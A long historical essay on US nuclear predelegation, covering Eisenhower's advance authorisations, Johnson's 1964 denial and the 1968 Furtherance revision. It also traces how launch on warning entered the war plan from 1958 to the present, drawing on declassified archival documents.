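The 1977 newspaper story opened with Ellsberg's claim that officers down to the rank of major had held presidential authority to order a nuclear attack. His later accounts of Kunsan do not support this. The major there had orders forbidding him to launch at all, so he had no written permission from Eisenhower or Felt. But he believed that commanding a base gave him the right to launch when his aircraft were in danger.

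He was also physically able to do so. His bombs did not yet have permissive action links, which are locks that need a code held elsewhere. Each plane carried only its pilot, so no other crew member could refuse to continue. The planes could fly out of radio contact with him within minutes.

Ellsberg thought news of an accident at another base might be enough to start the process. If a bomb had exploded by mistake on Okinawa and the major had heard only that a base had been hit, he would have launched his planes to save them. The pilots, who had never flown to the rendezvous point in a real alarm, would have circled there without a signal. They were supposed to go home if none came, but the silence could also have meant that Kunsan had been destroyed. If one pilot had drawn that conclusion and flown on, the others might have followed him, and neither the major nor the pilots would have needed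 any of the authority that Eisenhower delegated.

Under positive control, a pilot who heard nothing had to turn back, whereas Eisenhower's instructions eventually allowed the Atlantic commander to take silence as a sign of attack. The pilots' rule was safer in theory, but it depended on men in single-seat aircraft believing that silence meant peace.

Ellsberg also found that no procedure existed for recalling crews once they had received an authenticated order to attack. He thought few civilians knew this. The official explanation was that the Soviet Union might learn the recall code and use it. Air Force officers told Ellsberg they were really worried that a president might lose his nerve, or accept a Soviet surrender, while the bombers were still in the air. Ellsberg's finding is hard to reconcile with the Atlantic commander's instructions in the State Department's collection, which required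 him to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled. Practice may have differed between commands, or officials in Washington may have counted on a recall procedure that the forces in the Pacific had never set up.

### Kennedy leaves the authority in place

Ellsberg took his findings to the White House in January 1961. Paul Nitze, a senior Defense Department official, arranged for him to brief McGeorge Bundy alone, in Bundy's first weeks as national security adviser. Ellsberg told Bundy about Eisenhower's delegation, Felt's delegation, and the ways a false alarm or misunderstanding could set off the strategic forces.

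Goodpaster had shown Kennedy the book of advance authorisations before this briefing. On 30 January Bundy also sent him a memorandum that the National Security Archive lists among its documents on predelegation. Kennedy therefore knew about the authorisations within days of taking office, and he left them in force. Johnson later described the instructions as "continued in effect by President Kennedy". The Archive calls this a tacit reaffirmation, which is weaker than the "renewal" that Ellsberg reported in 1977.

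Kennedy's administration worried about control of nuclear weapons, especially in Europe. At the end of August 1961, with Berlin in crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara received a memorandum asking for urgent work to strengthen control over the weapons there. A task force under General Earle Partridge, the former head of continental air defence, took on the work. According to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, Partridge found the safeguards on American-held weapons adequate but wanted more protection against the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not really concentrated on the security of the weapons. According to the JFK Library's *National Security Action Memoranda* (1962), Bundy asked Rusk and McNamara in January 1962 to assess what General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, had told Kennedy about command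 procedures.

These efforts dealt mostly with who could get hold of a weapon and how orders would reach it. They did not change the commanders' written permission, and the problem that had led to it remained. Even Ellsberg, who was appalled by much of what he saw, told Fresh Air that delegation of this kind was "almost essential" in a nuclear age.

### Johnson renews the instructions

On 4 March 1964, the Joint Chiefs briefed Lyndon Johnson on a simplified version of the instructions. His military aide, General Chester Clifton, took handwritten notes on who would decide if commanders could not reach the president. The decision would go first to the vice president. If there was no vice president, Clifton wrote, "then the power is in McNamara's hands".

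The vice presidency was vacant that spring because Johnson had succeeded Kennedy. The Speaker of the House was next in line by law, but Clifton's notes leave him out. Burr explains that Johnson and his advisers assumed the power would stay with the president and the secretary of defense, whom officials together called the National Command Authority. So the emergency plan did not follow the legal line of succession even among civilians.

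McNamara recommended approval on 14 March and added one comment, which the government has censored. Johnson approved the instructions on 26 March, understanding them to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. He also asked Bundy to check with McNamara and Rusk that the instructions reflected the administration's agreed views. Johnson had made a similar decision at the 4 March meeting, when he agreed to release American air-defence warheads to Canadian forces after a surprise attack or once the American military had gone to its highest state of alert.

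### The denial of September 1964

Less than six months later, predelegation became an issue in the presidential election. The Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, raised it publicly, and Johnson answered in a speech in Seattle on 16 September that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons.

Bundy thought this was untrue and told Johnson so. On 22 September he offered Johnson two courses, which the State Department's editors describe in a note to Bundy's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Johnson could stand by the Seattle speech, which Bundy considered inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", or acknowledge that presidential instructions already existed for certain "very specialized contingencies". Bundy preferred the second.

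Johnson could have argued that the commanders would, in a sense, have been carrying out a presidential decision, because they could act only in circumstances that presidents had laid down. Bundy, with approved texts and summaries in front of him, did not think this defence was good enough.

The next day he sent Johnson his one-page summary of the four emergencies. He suggested that White House statements over the next few days might distinguish defensive use far from cities, where commanders had the most freedom, from use that would kill many civilians. Such a statement would have been more honest than the Seattle speech, but still incomplete if it had focused on shooting down bombers and left out the authority to use nuclear weapons on a battlefield in Germany or to attack the Soviet Union.

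Johnson never corrected the record, though Eisenhower had written the policy and could contradict him at any time. According to the Miller Center's *Conversation with McGeorge Bundy, September 24, 1964* (1964), Bundy told Johnson that Goodpaster and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would meet Eisenhower about the issue.

Officials continued to state the rule without qualification. In a government paper of 3 October 1966 on whether the United States would hand nuclear weapons to other countries, they wrote that responsibility for firing them rested with the president in law, in policy and by intention (National Security Archive, 1966). They may have believed it, since secrecy about predelegation was so tight, Burr notes, that even the writers of top-secret studies on the weaknesses of the command system could not discuss it. The locked satchel that an aide carries near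 the president, the best-known symbol of the rule, was also misleading. According to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*, it already held documents authorising emergency nuclear use in Eisenhower's time.

### The meeting of 14 October 1968

By March 1964 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. Between 1965 and 1967, officials at the White House, State Department and Pentagon exchanged papers about issues the instructions raised, but the government has released very little of that correspondence. In September 1968 Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara as defense secretary, recommended changing the instructions. He presented the proposal to Johnson in the Cabinet Room on 14 October, during a day of meetings mostly about Vietnam.

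The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record the whole discussion on one page. Clifford explained that the instructions covered the release of nuclear weapons if the president "has been killed or cannot be found", and then proposed three changes.

- The existing orders called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. The new ones would let commanders respond against one country only, and on a limited scale, because the attack might be small or accidental.
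- The reply to a conventional attack would be conventional. The existing plan made it nuclear.
- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one. The second was a summary of American nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the revision essential and added, "This was dangerous." Wheeler recommended approval, and three other senior officers agreed. The notes record no remarks by Johnson, who signed the changes the next day.

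Rusk is listed as present, but according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), he reached the White House more than an hour after the meeting began and probably missed the discussion. That official edition, published in 2002, left out Clifford's three proposals but kept Rostow's remark, so for ten years readers could see that Johnson's advisers had considered something dangerous, but not what it was. The full page came out in November 2012, nine years after it was first requested.

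### What the old orders required

Clifford's description doesn't match the earlier documents. The commanders' instructions of about December 1959 allowed retaliation "against the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". Bundy's 1964 summary named only the Soviet Union as a target. Eisenhower had asked about China in December 1958, and the deputy defense secretary told him that the wording did not rule out attacking it.

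The most likely explanation is the war plan. The first SIOP, from 1960, called for one massive attack on the whole communist bloc. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that it was "unfair" to bomb China if China had done nothing to start the war. A later version allowed the president to order "withholds", which spared particular countries or capitals. But a withhold applied only if someone ordered it, and Burr infers that the 1964 instructions did not tell commanders to do so. If so, a general who meant to retaliate against the Soviet Union would also have attacked China by default. The released copy of the 1964 instructions is too heavily censored to confirm this.

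Including China would have greatly increased the number of deaths. In the spring of 1961 the White House asked the Joint Chiefs, in a question Ellsberg had drafted, how many people the general war plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Their answer, as Ellsberg remembers it, was 275 million at once and 325 million within six months. Burr cites a lower, declassified estimate for that year's plan of 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese deaths, which means about half of those killed would have been in China. The plan had changed by 1968, so neither estimate shows exactly how many people an attack under Furtherance would have killed.

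Burr also writes that the old instructions required a full-scale nuclear attack even if the enemy had struck by accident or with conventional weapons. The claim about an accident follows from Clifford's reasons for the change, but the claim about a conventional attack is less certain. Clifford told Johnson that the planned reply to a conventional attack was nuclear, but he did not call it "full", and Bundy's summary had ruled out attacks on the Soviet Union itself in reply to an assault on American forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overrun the Seventh Army in 1967, the orders would more probably have led to nuclear strikes on the advancing armies than on Moscow and Beijing. Burr leaves open which plan Clifford meant.

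### How a fixed order removes judgment

Suppose a Soviet crew fires one missile by mistake in 1967 and destroys Washington. The head of the Strategic Air Command confirms that a nuclear weapon has exploded. He tries to reach the president, then a successor, then the secretary of defense, and fails. His radar shows no other missiles on the way, and he has no reason to think China is involved. Under the orders as Clifford described them, he must still attack both the Soviet Union and China with everything available.

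The general had to decide whether an attack had really taken place and whether the president was really out of reach. Once he had answered yes to both, nothing else he knew changed the required response, including whether the attack involved one missile or a thousand and whether it was accidental or planned.

Exercising judgment means letting the facts of a case affect the response. A fixed order settles the response before those facts exist. Johnson approved his version in March 1964, when he could not have known who would attack, with how much, or why. In the imagined case, a person gives the order and others carry it out under instructions a president signed, but nobody has decided that this particular attack deserves this response. The general could disobey, and perhaps he would. But his refusal would be the only protection against a disproportionate response, and the instructions were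 meant to make retaliation certain.

Fixed orders have the advantage that the president, rather than a general, chooses which countries to destroy. The more freedom a general has to fit the response to the attack, the more of that choice he makes. The 1968 revision reduced commanders' power to start a nuclear war by removing their instruction to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. It also let them decide more after a nuclear attack, including which country to strike and how hard. That freedom made a considered response more likely but left the president with less control over it. It would have helped only if the commander knew who had attacked, and he might not have known with Washington destroyed and his communications failing. The released papers do not explain what a "limited response" would have involved.

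Burr links the timing to the growth of Soviet forces. By the late 1960s the United States could no longer expect to destroy them in a first strike, so answering a small attack with an all-out one would have invited all-out retaliation. NATO had also moved away from automatic nuclear use in 1967. Neither reason explains why McNamara, who had argued for more flexible war plans, left the old orders in force for the rest of his time in office.

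The Joint Chiefs briefed the commanders on 4 November 1968 and then set a date for the new instructions to take effect. Censors have removed that date. They have also removed an opening paragraph about the president's control over the war plan from the latest release of a related cable, although an earlier release included it. Johnson's staff apparently passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had heard Richard Nixon renewed the authority "with certain modifications", but Burr found no record of whether Nixon changed Johnson's version.

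## How launch on warning entered the American war plan

The instructions that Johnson revised in October 1968 were meant for a war in which the president was dead or missing. That same year, planners at the Strategic Air Command studied a different danger, that a president who was alive and in contact would lose the use of his land-based missiles before he could decide whether to fire them. They concluded that the best military response was to fire on warning. Civilian officials had known of the idea for ten years and many had recoiled from it, but by 1979 it was an option in the war plan.

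### The first papers, 1958 to 1960

One of the earliest references to launch on warning in the released documents comes from a negotiation with Britain. In April 1958 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked Eisenhower for an agreed procedure for deciding on nuclear retaliation. Robert Fearey, a State Department official, then considered the situations in which the two governments might have to make that decision. According to *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), Fearey thought nobody would have time to consult once bombs were falling. If sensors had detected an attack that had not yet arrived, "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. He assumed that the allies might launch before anything had exploded.

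Fearey was describing a response to tactical warning, which is sensor evidence that an attack is already under way. American commanders had also hoped for strategic warning, or signs that an enemy was preparing to attack. They wanted to respond to such signs by striking first, and the first SIOP included an option to do so. But intelligence might miss or misread the preparations. Tactical warning looked easier to obtain, and commanders who acted on it would be launching just after the enemy instead of starting the war.

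Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on Eisenhower's science advisory committee, argued to the president on 3 June 1959 that if sensors could detect Soviet missiles as they took off, the United States would have time to fire its own "before they are destroyed". Wiesner and his colleagues doubted that satellites could detect the launches and preferred to put infrared detectors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

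A year later General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, said a proposed NATO missile force should be ready to react two to five minutes after a warning. Gerard Smith, by then the State Department's head of policy planning, took this to mean firing before Soviet missiles had landed. He pointed out that Norstad also wanted a force that could survive an attack, and questioned why such a force would need to react instantly.

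In July 1960 the National Security Council's Planning Board, which drafted papers for the council, asked whether the United States should change its doctrine on responding to warning of an attack as it came to depend on missiles. Bombers posed little difficulty because, under positive control, they could take off on a warning and return if it proved false. Missiles could not wait or turn back. A new radar network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, would give fifteen minutes' notice at best. The board found it "questionable" whether American doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the strength of a warning system alone. It wanted to rely instead on sensors that reported actual nuclear explosions.

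### McNamara's refusal

Robert McNamara's early statements were ambiguous. In November 1961 he told Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send out the order, and launch all the alert bombers and some of the Atlas missiles, the first American ICBMs. Burr doubts that crews could have launched the cumbersome Atlas so quickly. McNamara was also answering a question about what the forces could do, and he did not recommend launching on warning.

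According to one witness, Robert McNamara strongly opposed launch on warning. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, wanted to deploy MIDAS satellites, which would spot Soviet missiles by the heat of their exhaust. At a meeting during the Kennedy administration, he argued that MIDAS would make launch on warning possible. The witness recalled that McNamara was "furious" and told Schriever that as long as he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, the United States "would never launch on warning", even if that took 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

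The National Security Archive (2019) traces the story to Jack Ruina, a Pentagon research chief, who recalled it in an interview. The Archive's editor knows of no document in which Schriever made the argument. Ruina was in a good position to know, because he had chaired a review of MIDAS for McNamara in 1961. *Space-Based Early Warning* (Richelson, 2007) reports that his group thought it impossible to predict whether a useful system would exist within ten years.

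McNamara's decisions are consistent with the story but don't prove it. In August 1962 he ordered the Air Force to drop its plans to deploy MIDAS. He thought the satellites cost too much and duplicated other systems, and that hardened silos had made early warning less important. The last reason bears on launch on warning. If enough missiles could survive an attack, the president could wait until after the attack to decide how to respond, and would not have to rely on a sensor's warning. McNamara's figure of 10,000 missiles, ten times the number he later judged sufficient, was an exaggerated way of saying that he would rather pay for missiles that could survive an attack than for the ability to launch quickly.

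Yet the missile he was buying, Minuteman, burned solid fuel, so crews could fire it within seconds. In October 1962 Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told Kennedy that the first twenty would be able to launch in thirty seconds once they were on normal alert. By 1964 the Air Force had assigned the missiles chiefly to about 600 "time-urgent" targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. It wanted to destroy them before the weapons there could hit the United States or its allies, an aim called damage limitation. This gave commanders a reason to fire early even if their own silos were safe.

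McNamara's aide Alain Enthoven also saw some use in the idea. In comments filed with papers from 1967, he listed "launch-on-warning tactics" among the things that gave the Soviet Union "a great deal to worry about".

### Fixed silos and better satellites

A hardened silo can withstand a near miss but not a direct hit, so silos protected American missiles only while Soviet missiles were inaccurate. By the end of the 1960s, American officials were worried about the SS-9, a huge Soviet ICBM. They expected the Soviet Union to fit it with several accurate warheads that could each be aimed at a different target, so that one SS-9 could threaten several American missiles.

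At an interagency meeting in March 1971, the Defense Department expected the threat by the middle of the decade, while the intelligence agencies saw no problem until later. Some people argued that the threat hardly mattered, because missiles on submarines would survive and could still destroy Soviet cities. That argument was strong if the force was meant to deter an attack on the United States, but weaker if it was meant to destroy Soviet bases and missile sites quickly, because the submarine missiles of the time were much less accurate.

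Richelson dates the turning point for warning satellites to May 1963, when the seventh MIDAS test satellite clearly detected American missile launches. After more tests in 1966, the government decided to build an operational system, the Defense Support Program. Its first satellite, launched in November 1970, missed its orbit, but the second reached a position where it could monitor Soviet and Chinese launches continuously. Satellites roughly doubled the fifteen minutes' warning that radars gave, because they could detect a missile's exhaust soon after take-off, before the missile had risen high enough for radar to detect it.

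Satellites were also expected to give fewer false alarms than radar. In May 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, reported that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. He expected the new satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. Even at that rate, firing on the satellite's signal alone would have risked an accidental war every year. The case for launch on warning therefore depended on having a second sensor and enough time for someone to check it.

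Lynn was preparing Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to argue against the policy. Opponents of missile defences, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., had apparently suggested launch on warning as another way to save the Minuteman force. The White House, which wanted the defences, planned to tell newspaper columnists that launch on warning was "dangerous and irresponsible".

### What the launch crews practised

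By then the Strategic Air Command had already examined the question in a 1968 study of a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the American missiles from launching. Riding out such an attack would have left the missiles trapped in their silos, possibly until heavier Soviet weapons arrived. The planners judged that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive thinks this was probably because firing on warning would have reduced the president's control over the decision.

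The planners kept the idea and expected the political objections to fade as better sensors and "streamlined national command authority procedures" became available. Streamlining those procedures meant giving the president and the secretary of defense less time to consult and decide. The planners also listed changes to safety rules and crew checklists that would help crews launch missiles faster. Commanders could present most of these changes as improvements in readiness, and none required a president to announce that the United States would launch on warning.

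In public and in diplomacy, American officials avoided endorsing launch on warning. Gerard Smith, who now led the American delegation at the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, asked in 1970 whether governments should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning systems. The question annoyed General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer there. He told an American general that the general, "as a military man", should know the answer, and later hinted that American military manuals assumed launch on warning. On 19 May Smith reassured the Soviet side by citing a statement in which Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expressed the "hope" that no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy.

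Bruce Blair, who later criticized launch on warning (LOW), rehearsed it as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974. He told the National Security Archive that he "practiced LOW a hundred times" in those years, and recalled that the whole missile force and its command system "were geared to this timing".

Blair was speaking from memory decades later, and a junior officer underground would not have seen the options that advisers would put before the president. Launch crews would also have done much the same thing whether the president ordered a launch on warning or after an explosion. But other evidence supports him. In January 1971 a naval officer, Commander James Martin, told a government advisory committee that there were "about 20 minutes" in which the president might decide to launch on warning. He mentioned the option so casually that Burr suspects the war plan already included it.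 A few days later State Department intelligence analysts wrote as though the capability existed or soon would. The date when planners thought they had it is still classified, and Blair has suggested that it developed gradually.

### The argument for keeping Moscow uncertain

Most of the officials who defended launch on warning hoped no president would ever have to order it. They wanted Soviet leaders to believe that the United States might launch its missiles before an attack reached the silos. Soviet leaders would then have less reason to attack, because they could not count on destroying the missiles.

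Harold Brown, a physicist and former Air Force secretary on the arms-talks delegation, made this argument to Kissinger in May 1971. Nine years earlier, as the Pentagon's research director, he had warned the Air Force not to deploy MIDAS under cover of research launches. He now thought that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet strike on Minuteman "relatively risky and unattractive", though he conceded that the tactic was not a sure one. He recommended having the capability but did not necessarily want a doctrine of using it, perhaps to leave civilian leaders some flexibility in a crisis.

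Frank Perez, one of the State Department analysts, had gone further in January. He thought new sensors could show the president how large an attack was and where it was heading. The president could then launch 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles at important military targets away from cities, which might keep the war limited. This response would have been more discriminating than the all-out attack in the old Furtherance instructions. But it depended on the president getting a reliable picture of the attack within minutes, and a panel reviewing the Defense Department had reported in 1970 that possibly "no President could be sure" an attack was in progress until he had confirmation of nuclear explosions.

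American officials came to value launch on warning mainly for the uncertainty it created in Moscow. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Kissinger, now secretary of state, argued that the Soviet Union could hardly plan an attack on the silos when the United States could reply with submarines and bombers, or launch the Minuteman force on warning and cause 80 million Soviet casualties. He and senior Pentagon officials did not want Moscow to know whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it would do the United States no harm to "appear irrational" to Soviet leaders on this point.

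To be deterred, Soviet leaders only had to believe that the United States might launch on warning. But they could observe American missiles, satellites and exercises, so the threat was more convincing if the forces could carry it out. In 1975, RAND analysts led by Carl Builder recommended that the United States develop the technical ability to launch on warning for its deterrent value, but keep quiet about the policy because they expected critics to oppose it as dangerous. The Air Force wanted to demonstrate the ability by launching a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth cancelled the demonstration, perhaps because it would have been too controversial. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the government on weapons, made the deterrence argument for launch on warning publicly in *International Security* at the end of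 the 1970s.

### The argument against

Paul Nitze, a hawkish former deputy defense secretary, was very worried about the vulnerability of the silos. In October 1970 he saw three possible responses: build the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis, but accepted that the silos' vulnerability might force the United States to adopt it.

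Nitze mentioned a crisis, which is when deterrence is supposed to work best. K. Wayne Smith, who reviewed Brown's letter for Kissinger, feared instead that the capability would encourage one side or the other to act hastily. Soviet leaders might fire first if they thought the United States was about to launch its missiles. If both sides had already put their forces on alert, officers might believe an ambiguous signal that they would investigate calmly in a quiet week. Gerard Smith granted that Soviet uncertainty had "some deterrent value", but thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy would create more risk than it removed.

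Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" at the December 1975 meeting. Kissinger replied that command arrangements could ensure that nobody launched missiles without the president's authority. That would stop an officer from launching on his own, which was not really Iklé's concern, but it would not stop the president from giving a proper order because of a false report. Burr adds that Kissinger's safeguard would not have ruled out launches under predelegation if the president was out of action. Iklé took his objections to the *Washington Post* in June 1980, not long before he joined the Reagan administration.

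The Pentagon's own analysts made the fullest case against depending on launch on warning. In June 1978 they sent Brown, by then Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, a study of ways to modernise the ICBM force. They agreed that a credible ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence, but they did not consider it a substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. The president "could decide to retaliate in a few minutes", they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They added that he and every potential successor would need to know the warning systems thoroughly before a crisis began.

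Launch on warning was supposed to let the president decide while still alive, but the analysts also saw that it might require a new form of delegation. If communications with the president failed, someone else would have to receive the authority almost at once and decide in less time than earlier delegation had allowed. That person would need to be properly briefed and likely to survive. Eisenhower's instructions required a commander to make every effort to reach the president before retaliating, but a commander who did that while Soviet missiles were in flight would probably have lost the silos.

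### SIOP-5D

Brown nevertheless moved the option forward. A targeting review led by Leon Sloss, a Defense Department official, repeated the warnings about accidental war and about forcing the president into a "use or lose" choice, but recommended a special launch-under-attack option for ICBMs alone. The strike would hit a wide range of military and command targets and be planned to limit civilian deaths. Brown told officials to prepare the option for 1981 or 1982. He called it an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, not a replacement for making the missiles less vulnerable. He also kept it out of the war plans until it fitted properly with the other attack options.

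A launch-under-attack option had already entered the war plan on 1 October 1979, as part of SIOP-5D, the plan's latest version, according to a top-secret briefing by two Strategic Air Command colonels that December, which Burr obtained. The option used only Minuteman missiles, and planners classed it as a "selective" attack, one of the smaller choices open to the president.

William Odom, an Army officer on Carter's National Security Council staff, learned of it that autumn and was dismayed. He told his boss, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the ICBMs was under way. He believed planners had given little thought to the targets, many of which were Soviet silos that would be empty by the time American warheads arrived. The American strike could still provoke a major Soviet response. And if the president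 ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first would destroy many of the later warheads.

Odom's point about the silos is hard to answer. The Air Force had wanted to strike quickly to destroy Soviet missiles before they were launched, but under launch on warning the president fires because some are already in flight. The option would have limited damage only if Soviet commanders had held back many missiles and American missiles happened to be aimed at those. Odom asked Brzezinski to have Brown remove the option from the plan. The memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

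The targets Odom described were silos, not the broad list that Sloss's review had recommended, and the option appeared well before the date Brown had set. The released papers do not explain why, but the planners may have put in a simple version while the better one was being prepared. In his later history of American nuclear posture, Burr writes that the officers who prepared the SIOP worked in relative isolation in Nebraska and developed plans without reference to some of the guidance from Carter and Reagan. Civilians at the Pentagon began to gain some control over the process only in the mid-1980s.

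The option's name, "launch under attack", was also misleading, because it suggests that the United States would already have been hit. The Joint Chiefs defined it as a launch ordered by the national command authorities after tactical warning and "prior to first impact", which is also the definition of launch on warning. Some insiders used the term for a launch that waited until sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Blair said that it had a particular meaning under the predelegation instructions, because a commander acting without the president had to wait for confirmation of an attack. Under the official definition, however, a launch under attack could come before the confirmation that the Planning Board had wanted in 1960.

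### Carter's and Reagan's directives

In July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, his guidance on how the United States would use nuclear weapons. It stated that launch on warning was not American policy, but it required the armed forces to have "pre-planned options" for launching on warning if vulnerable American ICBMs came under attack.

Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 of 1981 set a similar policy. The United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it had to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond. Reagan also ordered that bombers be ready to take off on warning, since they could turn back. The National Security Archive reads this as apparently ruling out launch on warning for ICBMs while keeping the launch-under-attack option in the SIOP. The Joint Chiefs defined the two terms in the same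 way, so the distinction probably would not have changed what a missile crew did.

The option also grew from Perez's idea of a limited reply with 200 to 300 missiles into an attack by all three parts of the nuclear force. Brown had favoured an attack by ICBMs alone, but the Strategic Air Command persuaded him that this would not achieve the war plan's objectives. During the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles and reclassified the option as a "major" attack. Adding submarine missiles was odd if the purpose was to save weapons from destruction, because those at sea were the most likely to survive. By then the option was also a fast way to start carrying out the main war plan.

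### A capability without a policy

For two decades officials had described launch on warning as something the United States could do but had not decided to do. This was accurate in one important sense, because no released directive ordered a president to launch on warning, and a president who received a warning could have chosen to wait.

But the capability required constant preparation. Missiles had to be ready at every hour, crews had to drill until they could meet the timing, and planners had to choose targets beforehand. Officials had to find ways to ask the president for a decision within minutes. In 1981, Pentagon analysts concluded that the chance of carrying out a launch under attack was "extremely low" because Soviet submarines could strike the command system too soon. The Reagan administration kept the option and spent heavily on improving command and communications. An important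 motive was to make a prompt launch possible. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that launch under attack became the preeminent option of the Cold War and that the command system was designed for it, although a president could also have chosen to delay the response.

Because of this preparation, a president who wanted to ride out an attack would have had to reject an option that was ready to use, while military advisers explained that the ICBMs might soon be destroyed. Pentagon analysts worried in 1978 about a president being "jammed" in this way. A directive against relying on launch on warning prohibited planners from making it the country's only means of retaliation, but it could not give the president more time or make waiting seem less dangerous.

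### Why the option survived

The Minuteman force stayed on alert after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. As a presidential candidate in May 2000, George W. Bush called the capability for a "quick launch within minutes of warning" an unnecessary vestige of the Cold War. He said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorised launch. Barack Obama later called for reducing the role of launch under attack in American planning, but neither president changed the posture.

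The National Security Archive speculates that they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. Congress was another obstacle. Burr noted in 2001 that defence legislation had barred the executive branch since 1996 from taking the missile force off alert, so Bush would have needed to persuade Congress or challenge the law's constitutionality. As Burr describes it, the law applied only to the missiles' alert status, so a president could presumably have told war planners to stop preparing for launch under attack while leaving the missiles ready to fire. The president would then have had to accept that an enemy might destroy the missiles in their silos, and to justify the cost of keeping them.

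The most recent full official statement is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), an unclassified summary of guidance that President Joe Biden reportedly issued that April (Mount and Kristensen 2024: *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*). ICBMs remain on day-to-day alert, and the United States keeps the ability to launch during a nuclear attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. That is close to what Reagan signed 43 years earlier. Biden's guidance also told the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch while under attack, which implies that some pressure remains. The department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions that inform and carry out the president's nuclear decisions, and a launch on warning would be compatible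 with that promise.

Officials in Donald Trump's second administration still value the missiles for their speed. In April 2026, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence policy, told a House subcommittee that ICBMs were both the "most responsive" part of the nuclear force and "highly survivable" (Kadlec 2026, *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*). He seems to have meant that an enemy would need an enormous attack to destroy hundreds of silos. If the missiles would survive an attack in their silos, the president has little need to launch them within minutes. But calling them survivable assumes launch on warning if they would survive only by being launched before the attack arrived.

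In August 2026 the Pentagon was drafting new guidance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wanted more options for limited nuclear use in regional wars. He was also reportedly willing to give less weight to damage limitation, the aim that had made Soviet missile sites "time-urgent" in the 1960s. The group's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), published earlier that month, argues that this aim also pushes Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, for fear of losing their weapons to an American strike. Dropping it would remove one of the original American reasons for speed. But the silos would remain just as exposed, and the Pentagon plans to replace Minuteman with Sentinel, another silo-based missile.

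## Minutes to decide: the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980

Under launch on warning, the president would have had only part of a Soviet missile's 30-minute flight to decide whether to launch. The warning system gave several false alarms in the months after the option entered the war plan in October 1979, so false alarms also had to be identified within those few minutes.

### The time budget

In the 1970s analysts at McDonnell Douglas, a defence contractor, added up the time needed between a president's decision and a launch. According to the National Security Archive, they allowed four minutes to decode messages and transmit the launch command, and another 11 for the crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute it. The 11 minutes surprised the analysts. Crews had once needed six, but the Air Force had lengthened the interval so that no crew would try to launch before all the others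 were ready.

Bruce Blair, who had rehearsed these launches as a Minuteman officer, told the Archive that the study was wrong and that crews in his time needed three minutes at most, though the longer figure may have been the standard in the late 1960s. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, RAND, 1975), which the Archive also quotes, gives an estimate of about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles were too high for warheads falling on the silos to destroy them.

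The warning time is also shorter than the flight time, because no sensor reports a missile the moment it is fired. Wainstein and colleagues, in their history of strategic command, estimate that satellites give perhaps 27 minutes of warning and radar about 15. The table starts with these figures and subtracts each estimate of the time needed for the launch steps.

| Estimate | Minutes to send the order and launch | Left from 30 minutes of flight | Left from 27 minutes of satellite warning | Left from 15 minutes of radar warning |
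|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas | 4 + 11 = 15 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| The same, with Blair's figure for crews | 4 + 3 = 7 | 23 | 20 | 8 |
| RAND | 7 | 23 | 20 | 8 |

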